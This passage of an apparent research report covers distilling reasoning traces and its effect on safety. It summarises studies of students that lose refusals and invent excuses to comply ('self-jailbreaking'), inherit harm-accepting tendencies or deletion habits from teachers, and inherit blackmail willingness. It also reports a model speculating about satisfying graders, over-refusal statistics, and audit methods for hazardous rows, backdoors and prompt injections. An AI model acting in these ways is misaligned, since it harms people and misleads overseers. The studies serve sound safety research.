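None of the listed targets is a clearly hazardous field such as biological weapons research, although coding and tool use are dual-use skills. The report is evidence of large-scale attempts to copy general abilities, but gives little reason to think the companies obtained hazardous text.

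Anthropic argues that models built in this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that US companies use against weapons development and cyberattacks, but it reports no tests of the copied models. The claim is still partly true by definition, because a company's monitoring covers only its own service and not a student that someone runs on their own computer, however that student was trained.

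It is less certain whether safeguards within the model pass to the student. A student may imitate refusals that appear in the data, and its developer can add safety training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) of greater misuse when malicious actors copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Researchers can test whether a particular student refuses harmful requests, as Guha and colleagues did with their OpenThoughts3 model.

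Whether a student model frees its users from external safeguards also depends on the teacher. Anyone could already run QwQ-32B, the teacher for OpenThoughts3, without a company monitoring its use, so its students do not remove any such safeguard. The concern is greater for datasets with outputs from closed models, whose developers can block harmful requests and ban accounts.

### How much distillation contributes

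Anthropic's figures show how much Claude output the companies collected, but not how much their models improved. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the open Olmo models at the US institute Ai2, tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens.

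That is a substantial amount, given that the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Lambert accepted that the larger quantity could meaningfully improve a model. But quantity is a crude measure, because outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Lambert judged that distillation was not crucial to the abilities of the Chinese companies' models.

Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, reached a similar view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers and can let them shorten or skip some stages of training. Distillation cannot copy an entire model, whereas stealing its parameters would. Toner considered distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and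 said that public information does not show how much it contributes.

CNAS (2026), a US think tank, is more alarmed. It calls unauthorised distillation a strategic vulnerability and warns that Chinese models could replicate the cyber capabilities of systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI's experiment makes some transfer of cyber skill plausible, but a gain of several points on a benchmark falls far short of replicating the teacher.

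Lambert and Toner mainly discuss whether distillation explains the overall progress of Chinese AI. Distillation could have a modest effect on overall progress and still have a large effect in one field. In a later note, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert suggests that fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs is probably most useful when a model moves into a new domain, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. Lambert does not discuss hazardous fields, but a student with little earlier training in one might benefit in the same way.

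Even then, fine-tuning would be only the first step. According to the same note, a developer must find good questions, generate and filter more data, and then do extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as these later stages grow. In OpenAI's experiment, a light round of reinforcement learning raised scores by more than the difference between training on summaries and training on exact traces. A company with a large computing budget can do this work much more easily than a hobbyist who has downloaded a dataset.

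The abilities that a company copies can still reach hobbyists indirectly. If the company releases its model's parameters, other people can generate traces with that model and publish them. Lambert notes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, 2026) that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Each developer in such a chain adds data and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the final student's ability came from any one teacher.

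A dataset whose title names a leading model is also not necessarily more potent. Lambert observes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, as Guha and colleagues found with QwQ-32B. Project Solace contains almost 12.6 million conversations, not far short of the number Anthropic reported, but its file averages only about 11 kilobytes per conversation. Most of these conversations are probably much shorter than the exchanges in Lambert's estimate, and how much a student would learn from them depends on what they contain.

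## How harmless traces can weaken a student's safety

A student model can become less safe even when its training data contains nothing hazardous. Training on harmless reasoning can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The student can also pick up tendencies of the teacher model that wrote the traces, such as accepting harm to people for a business goal.

Neither lost refusals nor tendencies inherited from the teacher give the student new hazardous knowledge. But when a student refuses less, users can get more of what it learned in pretraining. Inherited tendencies matter most when the student works as an agent and makes its own choices. Researchers have measured lost refusals in many publicly available models, but most of the evidence on inherited tendencies comes from teachers they deliberately altered.

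### Refusals in the OpenThinker models

The OpenThoughts team trained one model on each of its last three datasets and tested how readily each model helped with harmful requests. All three models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that already had safety training.

Guha and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyrighted text. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the maximum score of 5. The team also gave the models 250 safe prompts from XSTest that only sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a process on a computer. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that a model declined to answer.

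| Model | Training examples | Harmfulness rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the starting model) | None | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 42.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 55.5% | 5.6% |

The starting model gave a maximally harmful response to 58 of the 400 requests, and OpenThinker3-7B gave one to 222. Over-refusal hardly changed, since the difference between 4.4% and 5.6% is three prompts.

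Guha and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between reasoning and safety because each generation reasoned better and was also more harmful. However, DeepSeek's own distilled R1 model of the same size, which they also tested, beat OpenThinker-7B on three of four reasoning benchmarks and had a lower harmfulness rate, at 30.5%. The three OpenThoughts datasets also differ in size and question sources, and the last one had a different teacher, so the results do not show which change reduced refusals the most. Guha and colleagues think the lack of any safety data in OpenThinker3's training probably contributed.

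The OpenThoughts recipe had no safety screening, so some harmful rows may also have contributed to these results. A much smaller dataset makes that explanation less likely.

### Models that reason themselves into compliance

The s1.1 models learned to reason from only about 1,000 traces on science, mathematics and puzzles. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, ICLR 2026) tested three of them along with six other reasoning models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

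Yong and Bach gave each reasoning model and the model it was built from 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The original models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2, so their percentages include much milder lapses than Guha and colleagues' percentages do.

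The traces often showed how a model arrived at a harmful answer. The model first noted that the request was illegal or dangerous, then invented a reason to help, such as that the user was a security professional testing defences or that the question was for a story. Nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this pattern self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse that a user would normally have to invent to get around a refusal.

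They used GPT-5 to find such passages, after checking it against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. Self-jailbreaking accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

The students probably did not copy the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 data for the excuses' most common phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them. But reasoning traces teach a student to consider other readings of a question, which is useful in mathematics. A student that does the same with a harmful request may settle on an innocent reading, although the study did not test this explanation.

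#### What changes inside the model

The evidence mostly suggests that fine-tuning weakens refusals without making a model forget what is harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its trace. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models directly whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe.

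*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by reading a model's internal activity. One test used a Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that already complied with 44% of harmful requests in its final answers. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that detects harmful requests from the model's activations, then fine-tuned the model 15 times on harmless data. At the end of the request, the original probe still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before.

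At the point where the model starts its reasoning, the probe kept 97% or more of its original separation after the model trained on medical exam questions, 80% to 89% after school mathematics, and 60% to 70% after general instructions. The model therefore still encodes that a request is harmful, but less of that signal may reach the point where it begins to respond.

Yong and Bach examined this in one model, s1.1-7B. They identified two directions in its activations, each a pattern of activity associated with a particular trait. One tracks how compliant the model is, and the other tracks its internal estimate of how harmful the request is. s1.1-7B was far more compliant than the model it was built from, even before it generated any text.

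The excuses then made the model more willing to comply. In 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence (one containing such an excuse) raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. To check that the sentence itself was responsible, Yong and Bach had the model write a different sentence, without an excuse, at the same point in the trace, and the scores barely changed. When they raised the perceived-harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

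This is good causal evidence for s1.1-7B, but other models may work differently. It also fits an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models became safer when forced to answer without thinking.

Models can also lose refusals without training on trace datasets. Two of the nine models had gained their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning alone, and they showed the same pattern.

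#### Fifty safety examples

As a remedy, Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 traces for s1.1-7B and trained the model again from the start. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests on the safety benchmarks and did as well as the original on mathematics and science.

The model still invented excuses in the traces of about 37% of its safe responses, but then declined. If someone used it as a teacher, those excuses would become training text for the next student, even though the answers were refusals.

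The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a safety dataset of 1,000 examples. Training on much more of this data can make a model refuse safe requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a distilled R1 model that had been through a separate round of STAR-1 training, and the model refused 36.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 1.6%.

### Effects beyond refusals

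Safety training instils other behaviours besides refusal. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chatbots from the same families on toxicity, stereotypes, moral judgement, privacy and other measures. It sorted the reasoning models into three groups by training method. All had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before reasoning training | Supervised fine-tuning on traces | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from a stronger teacher |
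|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under a neutral instruction | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Correct judgements on short moral questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to answer those moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the worst results here. Distillation left toxicity almost unchanged and improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of how to protect personal data, distilled models leaked it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the originals. But distilled models resisted only 20% of adversarial harmful prompts, compared with 80% for the originals.

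The two groups that trained on traces are more alike than their labels suggest. The supervised fine-tuning group includes s1.1, whose traces also came from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The groups differ more obviously in the amount of data, since DeepSeek's distilled models trained on about 800,000 examples. The results are therefore weak evidence that one method is safer than the other.

The refusal figures indicate that reasoning training can make a model either more compliant or more likely to refuse. The group of models that refused 83% of ordinary moral questions also refused 74% of general-knowledge questions that it should have been able to answer. These refusals made the models less useful without making them safer. In the OpenThinker models, over-refusal stayed low while harmful answers increased.

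Kini and colleagues suggest that the common factor is drift, meaning how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original. If *Q* is the original model, *P* the reasoning model and *x* a prompt, they measure drift as

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = E[log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *Q*(*y* | *x*)],

where E is the average over responses *y* that the reasoning model writes. The result is zero if the two models would write every response with the same probability. It grows as the reasoning model writes text that the original would have found unlikely.

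The difference accumulates over the response. If each token adds 0.05 on average, a ten-token reply has a drift of 0.5 and a 2,000-token trace has a drift of 100. A model that writes long traces can therefore show a large drift even if each token adds only a little.

On the moral questions, drift was about 410 for the smallest s1.1 model and 27 for a distilled R1 model of the same size, which matches the much worse results of the supervised fine-tuning group. The match is poorer for toxicity, where the distilled model drifted slightly more than a model trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), yet toxicity rose much less in the distilled group. Kini and colleagues present drift as a diagnostic and do not claim that it causes the damage. A developer could treat a large value as a reason to run further tests.

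### Subliminal learning

A student may also acquire a specific tendency of its teacher from text unrelated to that tendency. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same method could pass on misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour, through data that looked harmless. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote mathematical reasoning traces or code.

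Transmission required the teacher and the student to share the same base model. That would exclude many public trace datasets, whose users often train a student from a different model family. The work was published in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia's summary said that the mechanism was unclear and that favourite animals and trees were simple traits.

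*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) raises the further possibility that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, called an adapter. If so, the effect may not appear in students that developers train in full. The two main experiments described next also used adapters, so this objection could apply to them.

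### Two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen tested whether a tendency can pass between different base models through correct answers to ordinary questions. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people and one less willing.

They measured this willingness with ManagerBench, in which a model plays an agent that must choose, in each scenario, between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which it chooses to avoid the harm. The original Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher 24.9%, a much larger change from the original.

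Tang and Yen drew on a pool of 16,364 science and technology questions and had each version of the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer. They kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and used each version's first correct response. The resulting datasets had the same questions and only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. They differed only in the wording and reasoning of the responses.

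The students nevertheless took on their teachers' attitudes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B showed 58.7% harm avoidance after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's responses and 31.0% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model from a different family, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%, a difference of 23.5 points. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so both students acquired most of the difference between them.

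Students of the unaltered teacher fell in between, at 45.6% for Qwen and 44.7% for Granite. This suggests the two altered teachers shifted their students in opposite directions. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order with a smaller gap.

The students' test scores did not reveal the safety problem. On new science questions, the Qwen student scored 57.9% with the harm-accepting teacher and 56.0% with the harm-avoiding one, and Granite scored about 64% with either. A developer who chose a dataset by benchmark performance, as the OpenThoughts team did, would have had no reason to avoid the harm-accepting teacher.

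Part of what the harm-avoiding students learned was a general caution, even where no person could get hurt. ManagerBench also has control scenarios in which only property is at risk and the agent should carry on with its task. The harm-avoiding students did so less often than they had before training.

### Which words carry the tendency

To find where the tendency was hidden, Tang and Yen compared the two teachers token by token. They gave both teachers the same response up to some point and recorded the token that each rated most likely to come next. They called the actual next token a divergence token if the teacher that had written the response predicted it and the other teacher predicted something else.

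Suppose the harm-accepting teacher wrote "The heat will spread through the rod", and that it predicts "spread" after "The heat will". If the harm-avoiding teacher predicts "move" there instead, "spread" is a divergence token. A reader would find neither word suspicious.

Only about 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, and many were everyday words. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's responses and never in the other teacher's. The signal therefore depends on where a word appears, so deleting a list of words would not remove it.

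Tang and Yen then trained new students but excluded these tokens from the loss, so the students still read them as context but did not learn to predict them. For comparison, Tang and Yen trained other students with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded from the loss.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm avoidance with the harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance with the harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
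|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out random tokens did not consistently narrow the gap. Compared with this, leaving out divergence tokens removed 64% of the gap for Granite and 28% for Qwen, without significantly changing test scores. A small share of the tokens therefore accounted for a large part of the tendency, but the remaining gaps were statistically significant, so other tokens must also contribute.

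The method is also hard to apply to a public dataset because it requires two versions of the teacher with opposite tendencies, which someone who downloads the traces will rarely have.

Having another model rewrite the responses did not solve the problem either. Tang and Yen tried three rewriters with each of the three students. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The rewriter could also influence the student. After Ministral-8B had rewritten the responses, the Qwen student became less harm-avoiding than it had been before training, whichever teacher had written the originals.

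The tendency could even pass to a student without any text from the teacher. In a separate experiment, the students wrote their own responses to 6,943 questions and the teachers only scored them. Harm avoidance in the Qwen student was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

The effect of later safety training depended on its form. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised harm avoidance in every student tested. It narrowed the gap between the students of the unaltered and harm-accepting teachers from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data sharply lowered harm avoidance, to below 8% in all four students.

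### Where imprinting was weak or absent

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and found a weaker effect. The Ministral-8B students still fell in the expected order, but with smaller differences. Among the Qwen students, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's, but the unaltered teacher's student did not consistently fall between them. The Granite students hardly differed.

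A smaller difference between the teachers does not seem to explain the weaker Mistral result. The two Mistral teachers differed in harm avoidance by 26.8 points, close to the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause. The study covered only two teacher families, so it is unclear whether the strong or the weak result is more typical.

The tendency also did not extend consistently to refusals when Tang and Yen tested the students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. If anything, the harm-accepting students in the table above were slightly less compliant than students of the unaltered teacher. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting Qwen student complied with 20.5% of requests, compared with 21.0% for the Qwen student of the unaltered teacher. For the Granite students, the figures were 7.0% and 9.0%.

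The teachers' similar refusal rates explain this result. The two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so they had little difference in refusals to pass on. The experiment shows that an attitude to harm in business decisions can change without a matching change in refusals. It does not test whether students of a teacher that seldom refuses would also seldom refuse.

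A standard refusal test could therefore miss an imprinted tendency. Some signs of the tendency appeared in a test of how agents use software tools when the permitted route keeps failing. When a forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher did. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

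### Destructive habits in agents

Tendencies like these could do more direct damage in agents, and people now share many agent logs as training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student would inherit a habit of deleting things.

Their teacher was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that tended to delete things when it could have taken a reversible action. It wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The team discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.

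The team then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the options included deleting the file, archiving it or flagging it for review. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. The plans were very short and usually committed to one action immediately, and a student that learns to act quickly will sometimes act destructively. To separate the two effects, the team trained students on plans from two harmless teachers. One had learned unrelated tasks, and the other had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. The team also built a test in which the agent could investigate before acting and its actions ran in a simulated system.

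| Model | Destructive first choice, single plan | Sessions that ended in irreversible destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher with unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher with the deletion habit | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Once the agents could investigate first, the students of the harmless teachers behaved much more like the original model, but the student of the destructive teacher still destroyed something in a third of its sessions. The most reliable estimate of the inherited habit is therefore the gap between this student and the one whose teacher used reversible actions, about 23 points in the longer test.

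The experiment was small, and its results varied widely. After filtering, the three training runs used 64, 245 and 127 plans. The resulting students chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials, so the average of 35.5% is a poor predictor of any one student's behavior. The effect also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but nobody has tested it in the largest models. In a realistic test with command-line tasks, a student showed a related behavior in only 2 of 26 cases, which Dang and colleagues say could be noise.

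They also could not identify what in the plans passed the habit to the student. A second language model searched the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and found one example in 1,200. Removing it did not reduce the effect. The filter may have contributed, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none from the harmless teachers, which also changed the mix of tasks that remained. Each remaining plan could then be harmless while the collection still reflected the teacher's habit.

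The students nearly always obeyed when the instructions forbade destruction. A teacher that was destructive only after a particular trigger phrase did not pass this behaviour on, but Dang and colleagues caution that this teacher had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

### Other traits that did or did not pass

A teacher can also pass on motivated reasoning, which means finding reasons for a choice it already favours. The models that Yong and Bach studied found reasons to comply in much the same way. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule against them.

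Koghuashvili trained six students on traces and answers from either this teacher or the original model. The students of the altered teacher also learned to rationalise, and the effect appeared in two other models. It occurred even when the training data consisted of dilemmas in which neither option broke a rule.

This is a short post from 30 November about a few small models. The effect is also easier to explain than subliminal learning, because the teacher's preference for gambles could be visible in the traces, and the student may have imitated the arguments it read. Such traces are still hard to catch when checking a dataset, because an argument for a permitted gamble looks harmless.

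Commercial models may inherit traits in similar ways. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models did not. They traced two of these traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test, largely to the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning responses.

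For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. This is possibly because the first teacher's remaining responses still carried the trait, while the new responses trained the student to behave differently. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, call the work an informal update and could not say which examples were responsible. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

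Some traits do not pass from teacher to student at all. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to an American open-weight model. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on politically sensitive questions about China than on similar questions about other subjects. The students became better at finance but were no more censored than the original model. The researchers' company, CTGT, sells AI to financial firms and so benefits from this conclusion, but it has released the data for others to check.

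The censorship in that study concerned a narrow set of topics that financial questions seldom raise. Tang and Yen's teachers differed in how they weighed harm against other goals, a difference that may affect a wider range of text. That could explain the different outcomes, but no study has compared the two kinds of trait directly. Predictions are also unreliable so far. In a contest to forecast how training one tendency changes others, described in megasilverfist's *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (2026), the best entries did only modestly better than chance.

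## What audits of trace datasets can show

In a content audit, people or classifiers check a dataset's questions, traces and answers and count the rows that meet a stated definition, such as one for hazardous operational content. They can do this before anyone trains a model on the data. The result may be an exact count but is more often an estimate from a sample.

Tests of a trained model do not establish whether its training data contains hazardous rows. Guha and colleagues measured how often the OpenThinker models complied with harmful requests, but their safety analysis did not cover the models' training rows. High compliance does not imply that those rows are hazardous, because training on harmless traces can also weaken refusals. A model trained on a dataset with a few hazardous rows could still pass a refusal test.

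A licence check covers who made the data and on what terms others may use it. It does not establish whether the data is hazardous, because hazardous rows can have a permissive licence, and someone may have collected harmless rows, such as algebra problems, in breach of a provider's terms.

### Audits published so far

No published audit appears to have counted the hazardous rows in a named public trace dataset. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) states that it does not provide a full content audit and advises people who download the raw data to screen it themselves.

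The nearest equivalent is an audit of ordinary chatbot training data. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) labelled two widely used public datasets, Tulu 3 (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). For safety, they used Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the Meta classifier described above. It rated 97% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk as safe, so it may have flagged as many as about 28,000 rows in Tulu 3.

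These percentages don't measure how common hazardous content is, because Llama Guard covers many kinds of policy violation. Tulu 3 also deliberately includes safety examples, so some of the flagged rows may be harmful requests followed by refusals. The safety labels had almost no correlation with the quality ratings, so keeping only the highest-rated rows is unlikely to remove the unsafe ones.

Classifiers can flag many harmless documents as hazardous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a check on a classifier that scored documents in a large pretraining corpus for severity, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Of 975 documents scored 5, the check confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Trace datasets contain a lot of code and some chemistry, so they could easily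 trigger the same errors.

The classifier rarely scored a severe document as only moderate or significant. Of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, the check raised just three to severe. But it did not include documents with lower scores, so how many of those are severe is unknown.

Developers can also audit their own training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Such a review can evidently detect a pattern that occurs in about one in a thousand transcripts.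 However, Anthropic was looking for unwanted behaviour rather than hazardous text, and outsiders cannot repeat the review.

### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who cannot check every row can check a random sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 1.2 million rows and an auditor finds no hazardous content in 3,000 random ones. If *p* is the share of hazardous rows in the whole dataset, the probability of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

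(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

The clean sample is therefore compatible with a hazard rate of up to about 0.1%, or 1,200 rows. If the rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one hazardous row more than 95% of the time. For any clean sample, dividing 3 by the number of rows checked gives a good approximation of this upper bound. To lower the bound to 120 rows, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 30,000 rows.

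The bound also holds only if the auditor recognises every hazardous row. At the average length of the OpenThoughts3 traces, 3,000 rows contain about 35 million tokens, as much text as a few hundred novels, so an automated judge would have to read most of them. If it recognised only 80% of hazardous rows, the upper bound would rise to 0.125%, or 1,500 rows in the full dataset.

An audit's findings also depend on how the auditor draws the sample. The OpenThoughts team had the teacher model answer each question 16 times. If a file kept those answers together, its first 3,000 rows would cover only about 188 questions, and finding no hazardous content in them would be weak evidence about the rest.

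An auditor can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on the riskiest subjects. Suppose the invented dataset has the same mix of subjects as OpenThoughts3, in which about 100,000 rows concern science. A random sample of 3,000 rows would include about 250 of them. If all 250 were clean, the upper bound for the science rows alone would be about 1.2%, which is again 1,200 rows. If the auditor took all 3,000 rows from the science section and found nothing, that bound would fall to about 100 rows. The auditor would then need a separate sample to learn anything about the code rows.

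### Why most flags can be false alarms

Auditors can also run a detector over every row instead of sampling. For a second invented example, suppose that one row in 10,000 is hazardous, or 120 rows in the same dataset of 1.2 million. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the hazardous rows (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The detector would flag about 12,100 rows, of which only 108 would be hazardous. Harmless rows are so much more common that more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms, even though the detector classifies 99% of harmless rows correctly.

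The table compares this result with two variations. In one, a second detector with the same error rates checks every flagged row. The other uses the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best of their guard models at judging traces. All three use the invented hazard rate.

| Detector | Hazardous rows flagged | Harmless rows flagged | Hazardous rows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
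| Invented detector | 108 | About 12,000 | 12 |
| Two invented detectors in sequence | About 97 | About 120 | About 23 |
| Detector with YuFeng-XGuard-8B's error rates | About 104 | About 189,000 | About 16 |

The second detector leaves few enough flagged rows for a person to read, but 11 more hazardous rows are missed. This result assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Real detectors often misclassify the same texts, such as chemical safety data sheets, so the reduction in flagged rows would probably be smaller.

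The YuFeng-XGuard-8B figures are likely too pessimistic for a dataset of mathematics and code, because the safe traces in a benchmark of mostly unsafe prompts are probably harder to judge than algebra. An auditor would need to measure the false-alarm rate on the kind of data being audited.

Without that rate, readers can learn very little from the number of flags. The hypothetical detector would flag about 12,000 rows even in a dataset with no hazardous content, only about 100 fewer than in the example. The flagged shares for Tulu 3 and SmolTalk have the same weakness.

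Missed rows are even harder to measure. The hypothetical detector misses 12 hazardous rows among the almost 1.19 million it does not flag, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged rows would almost certainly contain none of the 12. An auditor therefore has to estimate recall separately, by testing the detector on texts that experts have already judged hazardous.

### A general audit tool

Some software can automate much of this work. Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025), a platform for training and testing AI agents, includes an audit tool for the data that developers use after pretraining. It has 23 checkers, which cover 13 types of risk:

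- harmful content, toxicity and bias
- leaks of personal data, and of secrets such as access keys
- jailbreak prompts, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a model that reads it
- backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- faulty data: factual errors, self-contradictions, responses that ignore the instructions, and swapped labels for better and worse responses

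Some checkers look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a bank card number. Others use a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model as a judge. The classifier for harmful content is based on Llama Guard. Unlike the others, the backdoor checker has to process the whole dataset at once, looking for statistical clusters of suspicious rows.

Shanghai AI Lab tested the tool on about 100 samples for each type of risk. Its average recall was 80.46%, compared with 48.62% for the best of four alternatives. Much of that lead came from detecting faulty data and backdoors, which most of the alternatives were not built to find. On harmful content, the type closest to hazardous text, Llama Guard 3 found 99% of the samples.

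These results do not show how well the tool would work on a trace dataset, because Shanghai AI Lab reports no test on reasoning traces. The lab also gives no false-alarm rate, so an auditor cannot estimate how many harmless rows the tool would flag.

The tool also combines the risks into an overall safety score, with weights that the user can change. A dataset with a few very dangerous rows might still score well, so the tool's results for individual rows are more useful for finding hazardous text than the overall score.

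Checking for secrets is particularly relevant to coding agent logs, since *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports access keys and tokens in the hidden reasoning of agent sessions that people had published online.

### Scoring rows by their effect on a model

A content audit will miss rows that contain nothing harmful but still weaken a model's safety. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for such rows by estimating how each row would change a model during training.

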